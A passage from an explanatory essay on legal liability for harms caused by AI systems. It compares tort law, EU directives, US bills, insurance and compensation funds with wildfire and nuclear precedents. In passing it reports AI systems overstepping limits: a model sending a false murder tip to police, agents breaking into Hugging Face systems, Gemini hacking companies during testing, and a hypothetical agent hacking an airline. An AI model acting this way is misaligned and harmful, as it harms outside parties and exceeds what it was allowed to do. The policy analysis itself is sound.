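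Some near misses also leave nobody with a reason to sue. The false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police was marked as spam, so it would be hard to find a plaintiff with a substantial loss. A regulator could handle such cases better if it could penalise a company for breaking a safety rule even when the breach caused no harm, as the CPUC can.

### Would existing law be enough?

In *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), the law professor Anat Lior argues that AI needs no special system of liability. Tort law, the civil law of wrongful harm, adapted to factories, cars and the internet, and she expects it to adapt to AI too.

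A victim usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and a developer can say that nobody predicted this particular failure. Lior answers that courts can define the risk more broadly. Developers know that models sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them, so a court could treat a failure of that type as foreseeable even if its details surprised everyone. This is a good answer on foreseeability, but Weil's main concern is that negligence law also requires the victim to identify a reasonable precaution the developer failed to take, and there may not have been one.

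Lior also wants courts to apply respondeat superior to AI agents. The people or companies with the most control over an agent would be liable for what it did, much as employers are liable for what their workers do. The liable party would often be the developer at first, and more often the operator as agents became common. If several companies shared control, the victim could recover the full amount from any of them.

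This would give victims much of what Weil wants, because they would not have to prove that the company itself was careless. But courts developed the rule for human workers, so extending it to software would be a substantial change. Lior and Weil therefore disagree partly about whether judges should reach a similar result through an old doctrine or a new one.

Lior's third suggestion, market share liability, is less promising. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women sued over cancers they blamed on DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, but could not tell which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. Lior thinks this could help people whose injuries from AI appear years later. But AI models differ in how safe they are, whereas the DES pills were essentially identical.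 A careful developer with 40% of the market might have to pay 40% of the losses from a rival's careless work.

Families have begun suing chatbot makers under existing law. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI chatbot service, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. The judge let a product liability claim go ahead, which UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites as a sign that courts are starting to treat AI systems as products. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who also killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025 with similar claims about ChatGPT. OpenAI denied causing his death and said he had misused the product.

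Even if a chatbot counts as a product, its victims may still have to prove something close to negligence. Product liability is strict when a single kettle leaves the factory defective and explodes. When the complaint is about the design shared by every kettle, many American courts weigh the design's risks against its usefulness, which is much closer to a negligence test. The policy writer Dean Ball notes in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that an influential 1998 guide for judges recommended this approach. Most complaints about chatbots concern design, since all users of a version get essentially the same model.

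European law will soon make it easier for individuals to get compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, that reaches the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link.

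But only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help a business if an AI agent broke into its computers. It also probably does not cover a model that escapes during a developer's own tests, before it reaches the market.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that several members of the European Parliament see gaps in the law after recent incidents with AI agents. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has said the EU's AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from such agents. The AI Act lets regulators question and fine developers, but the fines do not compensate victims.

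LawAI, an institute that researches law and AI, took a position between Lior's and Weil's in a statement to Congress. It expects existing law to work well in some respects but warns that courts may be slow to respond and may penalise the wrong companies. The gaps in European law support this view, since that law will protect a person with a defective app better than a company hacked by an escaped model.

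### The case against more lawsuits

Ball fears that tort liability could bring the growth of American software to "a dramatic halt". Software companies have rarely had to pay for the harm their products cause, partly because their contracts disclaim liability. He also doubts that any limit on liability would last, because judges and legal scholars built most of modern product liability without a vote and have gradually widened it. He compares the present system to a casino where a lucky few win large sums.

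The PacifiCorp litigation supports the last point, since the early jury awards averaged about ten times what other claimants received in settlements. Strict liability would not solve this, because the parties would still argue over what a loss is worth even if they no longer had to argue over whether the company was careful. A no-fault rule for AI would work better with a standard claims process, like the one Edison set up after the Eaton Fire.

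Ball wants to change the law. He suggests that AI systems could negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an AI agent, with the developer accepting more of the risk for a florist than for a hospital. In return, developers would receive protection from tort claims. This arrangement makes sense for the florist and the hospital, which know their own businesses and can refuse a bad offer.

Relying on contracts makes much less sense when the victim has no contract with the developer. One reader replied to Ball that these are the hard cases. Ball's contracts could include payments to such people, but two companies have little reason to pay strangers who cannot sue them. The reader added that the developer can invest in safety much more easily than the victim can. This is a strong reply, and it applies to utilities too, since the families in Paradise could not have inspected PG&E's hooks.

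Ball also considers a safe harbour, which protects a company from lawsuits if it meets certain conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) calls this approach a carrot, because companies earn immunity by accepting measures such as outside audits.

Legislators have proposed protecting AI developers from liability if they disclose certain information. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would shield a frontier developer from liability for the most serious harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A federal proposal, the RISE Act, would protect developers that disclose how they trained and tested their models. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project,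 a nonprofit whose team had advised on the bill, objected that a company could accept liability and keep its specifications secret.

A more serious weakness of the Illinois conditions is that a company can publish a good protocol and follow it badly. California's safety certificates for utilities have a similar problem.

### How far does the comparison with utilities hold?

Nearly everyone in PG&E's territory buys its power, so when the company spreads a loss among its customers, the loss falls largely on the people who benefit. An AI developer's customers are a narrower group, but the cost to each can still be manageable. A $1 billion loss divided among 50 million subscribers would cost each $20. A developer can also raise its prices without asking a regulator, unlike California's utilities.

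However, competition limits those price rises. If one developer's models cause more harm, it will need to charge more, and its customers can switch to a safer rival, which PG&E's customers could not do. No-fault payment is therefore a less certain way to spread losses from AI than from fires, but it could be a better incentive for care.

The biggest difference between PG&E and an AI developer is control. PG&E owned the tower, decided how often to inspect it and could have replaced the hook. A developer may not know that a hospital has connected its model to drug pumps without checking the doses. If the developer had to pay for every resulting injury, the hospital would have less reason to check. This is a good argument for keeping a negligence rule when harm depends mainly on a customer's choices.

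Deliberate misuse is a harder case for liability without fault. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to help build a weapon. The group would be liable, but it would probably have no money that a court could reach. Making the developer pay would compensate victims and encourage better safeguards, but it would also hold the developer responsible for someone else's crime, even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

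A developer's control also depends on how people get the model. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can monitor use, fix problems and cut off a dangerous customer. It loses this control once it releases the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with suitable computers run or alter it. A template bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI governance, would make developers strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from models released this way, for five years after release. That would encourage careful testing while the developer still has control, but it could discourage small developers from releasing useful models.

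In some recent incidents, the developer had at least as much control as a utility has over its power lines. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes how 700 OpenAI agents broke into secure systems at Hugging Face, an AI infrastructure company. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during testing in May. In both cases, the developer had built the model, no customer was involved, and the victims had not agreed to take part. Because a utility cannot control the wind, the argument for no-fault payment is stronger here than it is for many fires.

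Developers also hold most of the evidence. Cal Fire could collect the broken hook from under PG&E's tower, but an outsider cannot easily inspect how a company trained a model. In a separate bill on product liability, the Future of Life Institute (2026) describes developers' access to training data, test results and control mechanisms as "functionally exclusive". A no-fault rule would spare victims from proving carelessness with documents they may never see. They would still have to prove causation, and Weil accepts that liability is a poor remedy for harms with long causal chains, such as the spread of misinformation before an election.

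The lack of a price regulator for AI companies is a reason both against and for making them pay without proof of fault. A prudent utility can recover its costs from customers after a fire, but a careful AI developer would have no such protection. On the other hand, the CPUC can order a utility to inspect its towers before anything breaks. Without a regulator like that, the prospect of paying for harm is a more important reason for an AI company to be careful.

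Legislators should not copy the wildfire rule exactly, because it covers property damage but not deaths. If they did, a company could recover the cost of a damaged server without proving fault, while the family of someone killed by the same AI system would have to prove negligence. A better rule would cover both kinds of harm but apply only when the victim is an outsider and neither the developer nor the user intended what the model did. Negligence law could cover the other cases.

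### The SAFE AI Act and other bills

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This description suggests that the clause requires no proof of carelessness, which would make it a form of strict liability.

Much would depend on what "unintended" means. Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to find a cheap flight, and the agent breaks into an airline's computers to change the price. The developer would pay, because the airline is a third party and nobody intended the break-in. If the traveller had asked for the break-in, the developer could argue that it was intended. If the agent booked the wrong flight, the traveller could not use the clause, because a user is not a third party, but could rely on the contract or consumer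 law instead.

The bill is a long way from becoming law. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline on November 19, and the sponsors had released a discussion draft by early December. One of the three sponsors, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. It would not override stronger state laws, so a state could adopt a broader no-fault rule in the meantime.

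Other proposals would expand liability in different ways. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by several senators to make both the makers and the users of advanced models criminally and civilly liable.

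The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. A business that uses a developer's AI system could be liable if it misused the system or modified it without permission. Otherwise it could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This is a sensible way to protect a small shop that only bought a chatbot, while leaving the victim somebody to sue if the developer has gone bankrupt.

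Any such law also needs to address contracts that shift liability. A developer that owes a victim $10 million could otherwise use its contract to make the business that bought the model repay it. The business would bear the loss even though it could not change how the model worked. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would cancel contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's liability. It would also exempt users and the businesses that build on a model, though it would leave negligence law in place.

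### Where would the money come from?

A right to payment is worth little if the company cannot pay. Developers could buy insurance, or Congress could copy parts of the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law on nuclear accidents, and California's wildfire fund.

| Scheme | Who would pay | Limit | Incentive for care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Developers, through premiums | The insurer pays up to the policy limit; the developer owes the rest | Strong if premiums reflect risk, weak if every developer pays the same |
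| Nuclear-style pool | The developer's insurer, then all developers | A cap on total liability | Weak above the first layer, unless a regulator enforces safety |
| Fund like California's | Developers and their customers | A possible cap on what a careless developer must repay | Depends on the cap and on who judges carelessness |

Insurance can make a company more careful because an insurer can charge more for a risky model or refuse to cover it. Lior notes that some insurers, including Munich Re, already offer policies for AI risks. Other insurers want to avoid these risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An ordinary business liability policy with one of these exclusions may not cover a chatbot's mistakes.

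Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because a flaw in a shared AI model could lead all their customers to make claims at once. An insurer with 10,000 business customers might expect 1% of them to make a claim each year and set aside enough money for about 100 claims. Now suppose that all 10,000 use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance each year of a flaw that affects everyone. The average is still 100 claims a year, but the insurer would have no claims in most years and 10,000 in a year when the flaw occurs. Weil and colleagues warn of this kind of shared failure because many applications may depend on a few models.

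They recommend making insurance compulsory for some uses of AI. A developer that could not convince an insurer that its model was safe enough would then be unable to offer it for those uses. But they warn that catastrophic failures could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which may be more than insurers can cover. To set accurate premiums, insurers would also need much better evidence of how dangerous a model is.

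The Price-Anderson Act shows how an industry can cover a larger loss. The operator of a large nuclear plant must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The two layers provide roughly $16 billion. The owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether taxpayers should help.

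After a serious nuclear accident, victims do not have to prove negligence. The insurance also covers suppliers, so victims can be paid without first establishing whether the operator or the maker of a faulty pump was responsible. Shared coverage of this kind would be useful for AI, where a developer and its customer may blame each other for years.

The system does less to encourage care. Suppose an accident at one of 95 reactors costs $10 billion. The plant's insurer pays $500 million, and the reactor owners divide the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. The company that caused the accident pays the same amount per reactor as every other owner, only 1% of the total. It has other reasons to be careful, since it would lose a plant worth billions and federal inspectors watch how it runs the plant. An AI developer whose model hacked a bank would still have the model, and inspectors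 might never have checked it.

Weil rejects a nuclear-style cap for this reason. He argues that a cap makes sense if liability is meant to compensate victims, but not if it is meant to prevent catastrophes. He adds that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would do the same for frontier AI. Ball is more open to collective insurance for catastrophic risks because he thinks managers tend to ignore such extreme losses, which makes liability a weak deterrent.

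Both arguments are compatible with a pool that pays victims but does not protect a careless developer. Sharing the cost might even improve safety, since each developer would have a reason to check how well its rivals test their models. American nuclear companies had a similar reason to watch each other, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 they created an institute that inspects their plants.

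A fund like California's would pay victims before a regulator decided whether the company was at fault. For example, five developers might each contribute $2 billion a year for five years, creating a $50 billion fund. If one developer's model then did $30 billion of damage, the developer might pay the first $1 billion and the fund the other $29 billion. If the regulator later found that the developer had not been careful, the developer would have to repay the fund.

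An AI fund would need a cap on that repayment less than California's does. A region cannot do without its only electricity company, but customers of a bankrupt AI developer could usually switch to another. Without a cap, a careless developer could lose all its assets, which is the strongest incentive to be careful that liability can provide.

The fund would be harder to finance than California's. Electricity customers cannot easily avoid a surcharge on their bills, but AI customers could switch to a foreign developer or download a free model. Congress could require every company that sells AI in the United States to contribute, but it would be difficult to collect from foreign companies with few American assets. Weil raises the same problem about enforcing court judgments and suggests treaties that commit countries to enforcing each other's judgments.

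Equal contributions would also make careful developers subsidise careless ones. A fairer fund would charge more to companies whose models did badly in independent tests or had already caused harm. AI has no equivalent of the CPUC to run those tests and decide who had been careless. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act and two rival bills would each create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which could take on that work.

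No fund could pay for the worst outcomes that AI developers have warned about. Weil points out that nobody could sue after human extinction, and that courts might not function after a much smaller catastrophe. The three bills would also let the government block dangerous models, and this power matters far more than any right to compensation for harm on that scale.
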